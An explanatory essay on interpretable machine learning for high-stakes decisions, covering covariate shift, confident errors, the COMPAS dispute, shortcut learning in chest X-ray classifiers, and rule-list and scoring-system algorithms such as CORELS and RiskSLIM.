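# Interpretable machine learning for high-stakes decisions: worst-case estimates and visual explanations

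## What makes a decision high-stakes and a model opaque?

Interpretable machine learning is the study of models whose predictions people can follow and check. Interest in it comes mostly from settings where a program helps decide something important about a person. Banks use such programs to score loan applicants, courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and hospitals use them to look for disease in scans. These programs are classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign a case to a category, usually with a probability.

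A decision is high-stakes when an error seriously harms someone and is hard to reverse. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a guide for data analysts, distinguishes these decisions by how many errors people can tolerate. Machine learning developed through work on handwriting recognition, web images and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or missed case may be too many. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, lists harms that have already happened: people wrongly denied parole, bail decisions that released dangerous criminals, and a pollution model that rated heavily polluted air as safe to breathe.

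### From labelled X-rays to a decision

Suppose a hospital wants a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The developers start with labelled examples, which are images for which someone has recorded whether the patient had pneumonia. These collections can be large; *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including 112,120 from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) to bring the model's outputs as close to the labels as it can. The trained model is a function that takes an image *x* and returns *p*, an estimate of the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

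A probability is not yet a decision, so the hospital also picks a threshold *t*, and the program flags every image with *p* above *t* for urgent attention. Flagging a healthy patient is a false positive. Failing to flag a sick one is a false negative. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives, and where to set it depends on what each error costs. If a false negative costs *C*(miss) and a false positive costs *C*(alarm), flagging is the better bet when

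*p* × *C*(miss) > (1 − *p*) × *C*(alarm), which is the same as *p* > *C*(alarm) / (*C*(alarm) + *C*(miss)).

A hospital that considers a missed pneumonia nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every image with a predicted probability of pneumonia above 0.1. This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the images given a probability of 0.1 really show pneumonia.

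A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what a doctor would want to know about a classifier. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The classifier flags 45 of those 50, so its sensitivity is 90%. It correctly leaves 855 of the 950 healthy patients unflagged, so its specificity is also 90%. Its overall accuracy is 90% too, but a program that never flags anyone would score 95%. Of the 140 patients the classifier flags, only 45 are ill.

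Hospitals already use programs of this kind on a large scale. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays identified 209 previously undiagnosed lung malignancies.

### Why a good test score does not settle safety

Before release, developers count the classifier's errors on images kept out of training. This is a fair test of how the classifier will do on images like the ones it learned from. But the held-back images usually come from the same hospitals as the training images, with the same machines and mix of patients, and a new hospital may differ in both.

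*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained on one collection of chest X-rays scored well on held-back images from that collection but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems. The same thing happened when the researchers trained models on the second collection and tested them on the first. This surprised them, because the second collection came from a single region and they had expected it to contain fewer misleading regularities. They think the models had picked up marks of where an image came from rather than signs of disease.

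*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same pattern for every network design it compares. On outside images, the models typically kept their high sensitivity but lost specificity, meaning they flagged far too many healthy people. AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell much less than F1, which scores yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold. So a model may still rank patients tolerably well at a new hospital even though the threshold that suited the old one no longer works.

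Covariate shift is the simplest formal description of such a change. The cases met in use differ in kind from the training cases, while the link between a case's features *x* and its label *y* stays the same:

*P*(train)(*x*) ≠ *P*(use)(*x*), but *P*(train)(*y* | *x*) = *P*(use)(*y* | *x*).

The new hospital might treat much older patients. An X-ray with a given appearance would still be as likely to mean pneumonia, but appearances that were rare in training would now be common, and the learned function would do little better than guessing on them.

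The second half of that definition is a fairly generous assumption. It seems to fail for the COVID-19 models, at least for the features they relied on. A mark that accompanied the disease in one collection did not accompany it in the other, so the link itself had changed. Change can also occur without a move to a new hospital. In their survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) point out that the mix of cases can drift after a model's release, sometimes because of the release. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past spam filters.

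### Errors with a warning and errors without one

When an image is unfamiliar, *p* often stays close to 0 or 1. The hospital therefore cannot catch every unfamiliar case by sending images with a middling probability to a radiologist and letting the program handle the rest.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of model error, using terms it credits to Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost. A known unknown is a case that a model gets wrong with low confidence, where confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen label. An unknown unknown is a case that it gets wrong with high confidence. In *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017), the computer scientist Daniel Weld gives the example of a classifier trained to recognise dogs using only brown and black ones. Given a white dog, it may label it "not a dog" with high confidence.

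In a variant from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the training images show black dogs, and cats that are white or brown, so a rule based on colour alone makes no training errors. Noses, whiskers and eye shapes are also visible and would have worked better on new images, but nothing in training favours them over colour. The model learns the colour rule and labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Held-back images from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because they contain no white dogs either.

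A hospital that refers uncertain cases to a human will therefore catch known unknowns but miss unknown unknowns. Lakkaraju and colleagues look for these confident errors directly. Their method takes the cases that a model has confidently put into a category where false positives are harmful, and groups them by similar features and similar confidence. It then asks an expert for the true labels of a fixed number of cases. It starts with one case from each group, then samples mostly from groups where errors have already been found, and sometimes from groups that the expert has hardly sampled. The method depends on errors clustering, as the white dogs do, and on the recorded features being good enough to tell the clusters apart. It also needs cases from the place of use and someone who knows the right answers, which a hospital may not have when it first starts using the program.

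Other writers use "unknown unknowns" more broadly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, connects the term to categories that were missing from training, such as a disease that has no label in the X-ray collection. Experimenters can count confident errors, but nobody can list all the missing categories in advance.

### Two ways for a model to be opaque

Anyone who could see that the dog classifier sorted animals by colour would reject it, but users cannot see this when a model is opaque. Rudin distinguishes two reasons for opacity: the model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret.

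*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates complexity by comparing a linear model with a deep neural network. The linear model predicts salary from age and years of schooling by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. Anyone who reads the two numbers knows how the model works. A deep neural network, the usual kind of model for images, has millions or billions of parameters, and most of them act on other parameters' results and do not correspond directly to anything a person would recognise. Rudner and Toner dislike the term "black box" because researchers can look at every parameter and understand the arithmetic, even though they cannot connect the numbers to a question like why the network took a cat for a dog.

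The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use widely in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin cites evidence that its formula is not complicated, but outsiders cannot inspect it and may not even be able to run it on cases they choose. With a complicated but public network, they at least know its input variables and its form. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because a vendor has a reason to lengthen a short formula that a competitor could work out from its outputs.

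Secrecy and complexity also need different remedies. Publishing the formula would fix most of the problems with a simple secret model, but would do little for a radiologist using a network with several million parameters. A hospital that buys a commercial X-ray classifier may well have both problems.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response to opacity is to build an interpretable model, whose form is restricted so that a user can follow the computation behind each prediction. The salary model is a very small example. The other response is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. For an X-ray, the explanation is often a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the parts of the image that most affected the output.

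The user of an interpretable model can read its computation directly. A post-hoc explanation is a separate description of a model's computation, and it can be more or less faithful to what the model computes. Rudin regards the possible mismatch as a reason to avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions. Weld and Bansal are more accepting of post-hoc explanations. They recommend interpretable models when there is a moderate number of meaningful features, but think that explaining an opaque model may be the only option for images or text, which have millions of features.

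There is no general test for whether a model is interpretable. One proposal is that a person should be able to predict the model's output for a given input. Weld and Bansal prefer to call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature would change the output. Interpretability is a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which a person can see how all the variables act together to models with only a light restriction, such as a rule that predicted risk may never fall as a particular variable rises.

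Whether a model is opaque also depends on the domain. For a table of patient records, a model with few variables is usually easier to follow, since people can only keep about seven things in mind at once. But an X-ray model that used only seven pixels would be useless. A radiologist might be able to follow a model that compares parts of the new image with parts of earlier ones.

### The 2015 grants

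AI safety funders took up these worries early. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, chose 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the teams were to share about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Three of the grants are relevant here.

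Brian Ziebart, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, received $134,247 to work on prediction under covariate shift. According to the project summary in *AI Researcher Brian Ziebart* (Kumar, 2016), people become less certain as they move away from what they have experienced, while standard statistical models often become more certain. Ziebart proposed to find the worst case that still fits the training data and to make predictions with that case in mind. He gives the example of an image detector for cars that learned from daytime pictures and may keep making "strong predictions that are just inaccurate" at night.

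Fuxin Li, of Oregon State University, received $121,642 for the project "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". He planned to attach a confidence estimate to each prediction so that, for example, a robot would not act on a bad one. *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (Kumar, 2016) reports the first results, which concerned images altered very slightly to fool a network. Li's team detected these images with an AUC above 0.96, and could catch 90% of them while raising false alarms on fewer than 10% of normal images. That is a good result against tampering, but an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital is a different problem because nobody has tampered with it.

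Weld's grant has a less direct connection. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Daniel Weld* that the University of Washington researcher received $200,000 for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning", a project about stopping planning systems from causing harmful side effects. The project on explaining decisions in the original 2015 list was Manuela Veloso's at Carnegie Mellon University, and it dealt largely with robots. Weld's work on explanation became known later, through the Institute's articles about its grants and the 2018 survey with Bansal, which lists the grant among its funding sources.

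### Three safeguards

An interpretable model is meant to let people catch a bad rule, such as sorting animals by colour, before it goes into use. Training for the worst case aims to reduce confident errors on unfamiliar cases by pulling the probability back towards "don't know" where training data are lacking. Visual and interactive explanations help the model's user decide whether to trust a prediction. If a heatmap highlights a corner of the X-ray where there is no lung, the radiologist has a reason to overrule the prediction.

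People may like explanations that don't prevent wrong decisions. Weld and Bansal cite a finding by the psychologist Derek Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim is more likely to be true. If that carries over to hospitals, a heatmap could lead a radiologist to accept a wrong prediction.

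## Why replace an opaque model instead of explaining it?

An explanation that makes a wrong prediction look reasonable may be worse than no explanation. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks any attempt to explain an opaque model carries this risk, and that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead.

### An explanation is a second model

Rudin mostly has surrogate models in mind, which are simple models trained to imitate opaque ones. For example, a bank might score loan applicants with a neural network, and an analyst might fit a short rule to the network's outputs, such as "people who have missed payments on a current loan are likely to default". The analyst then shows loan officers the rule as an explanation of how the network works.

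The rule must disagree with the network about some applicants, because otherwise the bank could use the rule instead. A loan officer usually cannot tell whether the current applicant is one of them. Rudin describes a surrogate that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are then wrong, and she concludes that people can trust neither the explanations nor the model.

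That seems too strong, because an explanation that is right 90% of the time can still be useful if people can tell when it fails. The bank can run both models on every applicant and withhold the explanation whenever they disagree, which removes all the failures that the 90% figure counts. But the figure only measures how often the two models give the same answer. A surrogate can reach the same answer from different features, and running both models will not reveal that.

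The argument also applies less clearly to methods that do not build a second model. An attribution method divides a single prediction among the features of the case:

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's output, *b* is a baseline output, and each *a* is the share credited to one feature. In some methods the shares always add up exactly, so the explanation never gives the wrong total. However, many different divisions give the same total. Suppose a model multiplies two features, 2 and 3, to output 6. With a baseline of zero, crediting each feature with 3 gives the right total, and so does crediting them with 2 and 4. The user can't tell from either division that the model multiplies the features. Exact attributions can therefore still leave out how the model uses its inputs, which is another of Rudin's complaints.

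### COMPAS and the ProPublica dispute

The dispute over COMPAS, the secret risk score used in US courts, shows how a surrogate can match a model's outputs and still mislead people about which features the model uses. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, compares the score's errors for black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The county uses the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

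ProPublica also fitted a regression that used race, age, sex, prior offences and a few other factors to predict whether a defendant would get a medium or high score. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score.

Rudin regards this regression as a surrogate that ProPublica mistook for a description of COMPAS. In the Florida data, race correlates with age and criminal history. A surrogate that uses race can therefore reproduce the scores of a model that uses only age and criminal history. A judge might then read in an automatic explanation that a defendant scored high because he is black, even though the model never used his race.

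In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to work out what COMPAS computes. The company's guide gives the violence score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales based on answers about past violence, past noncompliance, and work and education. Only the two age terms can lower the score. They looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. If the guide were right, these scores would fall in a straight line as age rises.

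The scores followed a bent line instead of a straight one. For the general reoffending score, each extra year of age lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The company replied that the formula in its guide was informal and left out details such as transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in their rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, that the formula was an equation, and that practitioners or reporters could easily take it literally.

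After estimating the age curve, the researchers subtracted it from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race. Their most accurate model was only slightly better with race, with a typical error of 0.506 compared with 0.520 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

This does not clear COMPAS. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and could not check their assumptions against the real formula. They also wrongly fault ProPublica's regression for using a linear age term. ProPublica's published table has three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. But the bands may well have a similar weakness. On the researchers' curve, the raw score falls by about 0.8 between ages 25 and 45, while the regression treats everyone in that range as the same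 age. If the black defendants in the middle band are younger on average than the others, some of the effect of age will show up as an effect of race.

The gaps in error rates do not depend on the regression, so the point about surrogates does not apply to them. Rudin and colleagues instead dispute what the gaps mean, showing that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by the same measure.

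Outsiders could check ProPublica's work because it had published its data and code. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important problem in the datasets ProPublica had built for the two-year follow-up. Nobody outside the company behind COMPAS could examine COMPAS in the same way. But this is more an argument against secrecy than against complexity, because the COMPAS formula seems to be simple.

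### What explanations leave out

Complexity matters more for images. From a heatmap, a user learns which parts of an image mattered but not what the model did with them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute" on the same picture of a dog. Someone who saw only the husky heatmap might think it was a good reason to believe the prediction. (Whether heatmaps even mark the right places is a separate question.)

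Rudin makes a related objection to counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more savings. She might instead have qualified with a job paying $500 more a week. The more useful explanation is the one describing the change that is easier for her, but the bank doesn't know which that is, and she may not know until she tries.

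Rudin also uses as an example the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained. In their data, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of images from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Another network could identify which of the two systems an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could easily have used the hospital as a shortcut.

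One possible clue was the word "portable", which appears on some X-rays. Technicians use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department, and these patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Rudin says that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", people would have noticed this problem.

Post-hoc explanations helped expose the problem. Zech's blog post *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* includes heatmaps where the word "PORTABLE" and the edges of the image raise the predicted chance of disease. In some, the parts of the lung that look infected lower it. The published paper is more cautious, describing reliance on portable scans as something a network could learn. The researchers noticed the text marking those scans only when they looked through images by hand. The case is good evidence for inspecting a model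 before using it, but not clearly for replacing it with an interpretable one.

### Combining a score with other facts

A judge often knows things that are not in the database. COMPAS, for example, does not use the current charge. Rudin and colleagues found a defendant in the Florida data who faced a kidnapping charge, had no prior crimes, and received the lowest possible risk score. The judge has to adjust the score for the seriousness of the charge, but can't tell how large the adjustment should be without knowing how many points the defendant received for age or criminal record. Rudin thinks many judges may not know that COMPAS leaves out the charge.

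In its 2016 *Loomis* decision, the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge to COMPAS, stressing that the score is only advisory and that judges can discount it. But judges do not understand the calculation any better than the defence does. Rudin and colleagues argue that a judge who cannot combine the score with other facts must either ignore it, which leaves the whole decision to the judge's discretion, or more or less follow it, in which case the score is no longer just advisory.

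This argument seems stronger than the one about fidelity. A list of the most important factors would not help the judge much, because the judge needs the weights to account for a new fact. Even with the weights, a judge could add far too much to the estimated risk for a fact that hardly matters. Rudin and colleagues suggest that courts could limit adjustments, for instance by letting judges lower the estimated risk for mitigating factors but never raise it.

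### Mistakes in the inputs

The more inputs a model needs, the more chances people have to enter one wrongly. Rudin puts the number for COMPAS at more than 130. If staff get each item wrong 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that a form with 130 items contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73.

About 73% of forms would have an error somewhere.

The company disputes the number of inputs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the 137 COMPAS questions assess what help a person needs, and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". Rudin and colleagues conceded in 2020 that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. The same calculation with 26 items gives an error on about 23% of forms, and with six, about 6%. The company may be counting a whole subscale as one input, in which case staff would still have to enter several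 items for it.

Some errors change a score enough to change a decision, though many do not. According to Rudin and colleagues, Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score and noticed the mistake on his form only afterwards. He could not show that the mistake had affected his score, because he could not see how the company calculated it.

A short public formula would have let him redo the sum, but it would not have prevented the mistake. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a very simple scoring system, and the defendant was released before trial and killed a bystander.

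Rudin and colleagues also list defendants with long criminal records and very low COMPAS scores, and suspect that many of these scores come from bad data. They cannot tell whether the fault is in COMPAS, and public records also contain mistakes. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75% of them to the wrong records.

### Is it enough to test the model?

Doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should treat classifiers in the same way and judge them by their demonstrated accuracy. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes his view that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply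 a lethal prejudice", because patients suffer when doctors use a less accurate tool.

People can also be misled by what they think they understand. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly argued that careful validation protects patients better than explanation does.

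Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output does not help a patient unless the doctor uses it well. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would judge for themselves. For these pathologists, knowing why the tool had picked an area could matter more than the tool's overall accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors may refuse to use opaque tools, and that developers should take this preference seriously even if it is a prejudice. This is a fair point about adoption, but it does not show that interpretable tools lead to fewer wrong diagnoses.

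The comparison with drugs also makes classifiers seem better tested than they often are. A good drug trial measures whether patients get better, but validating a classifier often measures only whether its outputs match the labels. Zech and colleagues describe how a useless model could pass. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which is used to treat it. A network could learn to detect the tube, do well in testing, and then miss emergency patients who have not yet been treated. A network that relied on signs of a portable scanner might even do well at new hospitals, because doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for very sick patients. Someone has to think of testing the model on untreated patients, and examining how the model works is one way to get that idea.

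*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends opaque models, arguing that scientists can establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works, as they have done with instruments such as microscopes. But it supports trusting machine learning for images of black holes only where other methods provide an independent check. Hospitals can often get such a check, for example from a follow-up scan. Courts have more trouble, since nobody finds out whether a person detained because of a high risk score would have committed a crime if released.

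Lukas (2026) argues in *Epistemic Compression* that simple models hold up better when conditions change. In intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019, a neural network that predicted deaths had an AUC of 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on later data. A simple model with features chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas favors the simple model because its performance changed less. But the network still did slightly better on the later data, and part of its drop was probably ordinary overfitting to accidents of the training data. The result is therefore a stronger reason to distrust the network's first score than to replace the network.

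Human reasoning is also opaque, since people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. It can therefore seem unfair to expect a classifier to be more transparent than a colleague. Rudin and colleagues accept that a judge is a kind of black box, and they think judges who decide without data are more biased and less consistent. They therefore want judges to have risk scores, but they object to scores that are as hard to examine as the judge's own reasoning.

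### Gaming and profit

Some defenders of secrecy worry that people will game a model once they know how it works. Rudin answers that a model people can game was probably badly designed. If a credit score measures creditworthiness properly, people can raise their score only by becoming more creditworthy, which is what the bank wants.

Rudin's reply works when the inputs are causes of the outcome, or when people cannot easily change them. Nobody can change their age, and a criminal record is hard to hide. The reply works less well for questionnaires. One COMPAS question is how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and a defendant who knew how the answer counted could give a different one. The reply is therefore a better argument for models with a few verifiable inputs than for disclosure in general.

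Disclosure could also remove the profit that pays for developing models. Rudin accepts that this is a serious obstacle, since a company cannot easily charge for each use of a rule that anyone can read. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. For criminal justice, she and her colleagues think academics would develop the models even without a profit. In Florida, a public model with three rules predicts about as well as COMPAS. It is less obvious who would pay for labelling hundreds of thousands of X-rays.

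Rudin also thinks that secrecy gives companies the wrong incentives. A mistake in a score may keep someone in prison for extra years, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. However, a company can own a model without keeping it secret. By 2020 the owner of COMPAS was trying to make its model public under a patent, according to Rudin and colleagues.

### Rudin's two proposals and European law

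Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling the opaque one could then count as false advertising. She warns that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would do some good.

Her weaker proposal would require any organisation introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Buyers could then see what they would gain from the opaque model and decide whether it was worth it.

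Both proposals depend on someone making a serious effort to build the interpretable model. Under the ban, a company has little reason to look for an alternative that would make its own product illegal. Mandatory reporting forces the company to attempt one, but it could do a poor job. Rudin complains that machine learning researchers already tune rival methods poorly to make their own look better, and a vendor would have a stronger motive to do so. An independent body would probably have to build the comparison model, or at least check it.

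European law requires much less than this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rudin objected in 2019 that it was unclear whether any explanation an organisation provided had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

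The EU's AI Act is broader, with rules for high-risk systems that cover subjects including risk management, data quality, transparency and human oversight, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal*. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Stand-alone systems include those used for credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first.

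Neither law bans an opaque model just because an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or requires a developer to report how accurate the best interpretable model would be. A bank would not break either law merely by keeping its neural network and adding post-hoc explanations.

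## How are interpretable models built?

To replace its neural network, a bank would need a model that its staff could follow and that still predicted well. Such a model is often harder to train than a neural network, which learns through many small adjustments to its parameters. When a model must be short or use only small whole numbers, these small adjustments aren't possible, so training requires searching through a vast number of candidate models.

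### Rule lists and decision trees

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user goes down the list and takes the prediction of the first rule that fits. The public Florida model that predicts about as well as COMPAS is a rule list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, produced it with an algorithm called CORELS. It predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

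1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Two invented defendants show how the rules work. Marcus, who is 20 and has no record, fits the first rule, so the model predicts arrest. Denise is 35 and has three prior offences. She is too old for the first two rules and has too few offences for the third, so the model predicts no arrest. Marcus can see that his prediction will change on his 21st birthday even if nothing else about him does. A judge may well find that absurd, and can object to it because the rule is readable.

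CORELS starts from yes-or-no features and a stock of candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". It chooses some of them and puts them in order. Each rule then predicts whichever label is more common among the training cases that reach it. The algorithm looks for the list with the smallest value of

*R* = (share of training cases misclassified) + *λ* × (number of rules).

*λ* (lambda) is the penalty for each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule is penalized as much as misclassifying 1% of the training cases. In a training set of 7,000 people, a rule is therefore worth adding only if it prevents more than 70 errors. The same objective works for a decision tree, a branching series of questions, with the number of end points replacing the number of rules.

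The search is hard because the order of the rules matters. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 9,900 ways to choose and order two of them, and more than nine billion ways to choose and order five. The penalty for each rule limits how long the best list can be. A list with no rules, which gives everyone the more common label, is wrong at most half the time, so its *R* is at most 0.5. At *λ* = 0.01, the penalties alone would exceed 0.5 for a list of more than 50 rules. But there are still about 3 × 10⁹³ lists of up to 50 rules.

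CORELS avoids checking most of them by discarding many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of the training cases, so that *R* = 0.36. Suppose also that two other rules, placed at the start of a list, misclassify 34% of all the training cases. Later rules apply only to cases that the first two did not catch, so they can't undo these errors. Every list that begins with these two rules therefore has an *R* of at least 0.34 + 0.02 = 0.36. None can beat the best list so far, so CORELS can drop them all.

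CORELS also skips any rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases, because such a rule can't reduce errors enough to offset the penalty for adding it. When several lists begin with the same conditions in different orders, CORELS keeps only the most accurate order. Angelino and colleagues found that they could not solve most problems of a reasonable size without this step. With it, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best within about ten minutes, on data with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of cases.

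Older methods, such as the tree algorithms CART and C4.5, pick the best-looking question at each step and never revisit it. Rudin says that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. When the result is poor, the analyst can't tell whether the algorithm missed a better model or no short model would work. A proof of optimality resolves this, but only for the training data, the chosen *λ* and the conditions in the stock. If nobody supplied "aged 18 to 22" as a condition, the search cannot find it. On large datasets a proof may not be feasible, and the CORELS project page describes an option to stop the search early.

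Optimal trees are even harder to build, because there are far more trees than rule lists of a given depth. Rudin's group has been extending the approach to trees.

Rule lists become difficult to read as they grow. Each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier ones, so rule 30 means little without the 29 before it. One remedy is the falling rule list, which must put the highest-risk groups first. In a large tree, any one person's path may be short and easy to follow, but nobody can take in the whole tree and spot a bad branch before it affects someone.

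### Scoring systems

A rule list of this kind does not distinguish a defendant with four prior offences from one with forty. Scoring systems give more gradual answers by adding up points and converting the total into a probability. People have written them by hand for about a century. Rudin describes a 1928 parole model by the criminologist Ernest Burgess that gave points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

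Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that chooses the features and the points from data. It minimises

(average log loss) + *C*₀ × (number of features that receive points),

where the points must be whole numbers in a small range such as −5 to 5. Log loss is the penalty for a probabilistic prediction: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. A model that gave the truth a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1, and one that gave it 0.1 pays about 2.3, so confident errors are expensive. *C*₀ is the price of a feature, much like *λ* in a rule list. The survey *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) gives the reason for the limits on the points, which is that people find small whole numbers easier to add by hand.

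One application was a score for the risk of seizures in intensive care, which Ustun and Rudin describe as a collaboration with Massachusetts General Hospital. Many seizures in very ill patients cause no visible convulsions, so doctors look for them with an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The published score, 2HELPS2B, comes from 5,427 long recordings. *BIRDs (Brief Potentially Ictal Rhythmic Discharges) watching during EEG monitoring* lists its six items:

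| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure (BIRDs) | 2 |
| A history of seizures | 1 |
| Periodic discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side | 1 |
| Any periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than two per second | 1 |
| "Plus" features, which make a pattern look more like a seizure | 1 |
| Isolated discharges typical of epilepsy | 1 |

Suppose a patient has a history of seizures, isolated discharges and BIRDs. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. RiskSLIM adds a constant to the total and converts the result with the logistic function. The published risks match a constant of −3:

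*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73.

The patient's total of 4 means about a 73% chance of a seizure. Without the BIRDs, the total would be 2 and the risk 27%. A total of 0 means a 5% risk, and 6 or 7 means more than 95%. Each point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so the two points for BIRDs multiply them by about 7.4. In the study, BIRDs on their own had an odds ratio of 18.8. The score probably gives them less weight partly because patients with BIRDs often have other findings that also add points.

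The score matters for decisions because long recordings are expensive. Where resources are limited, prolonged monitoring of some patients may also restrict access for others, according to *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*. An hour of EEG was enough for the score to identify low-risk patients accurately. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) evaluated the score on 670 routine recordings in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*.

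Anyone can check the addition, but checking the inputs takes a specialist, who has to look at the trace and decide whether a burst of waves counts as BIRDs. Neurologists later proposed separating possible BIRDs from definite ones, and the score gives two points for either.

### Why rounding is not enough

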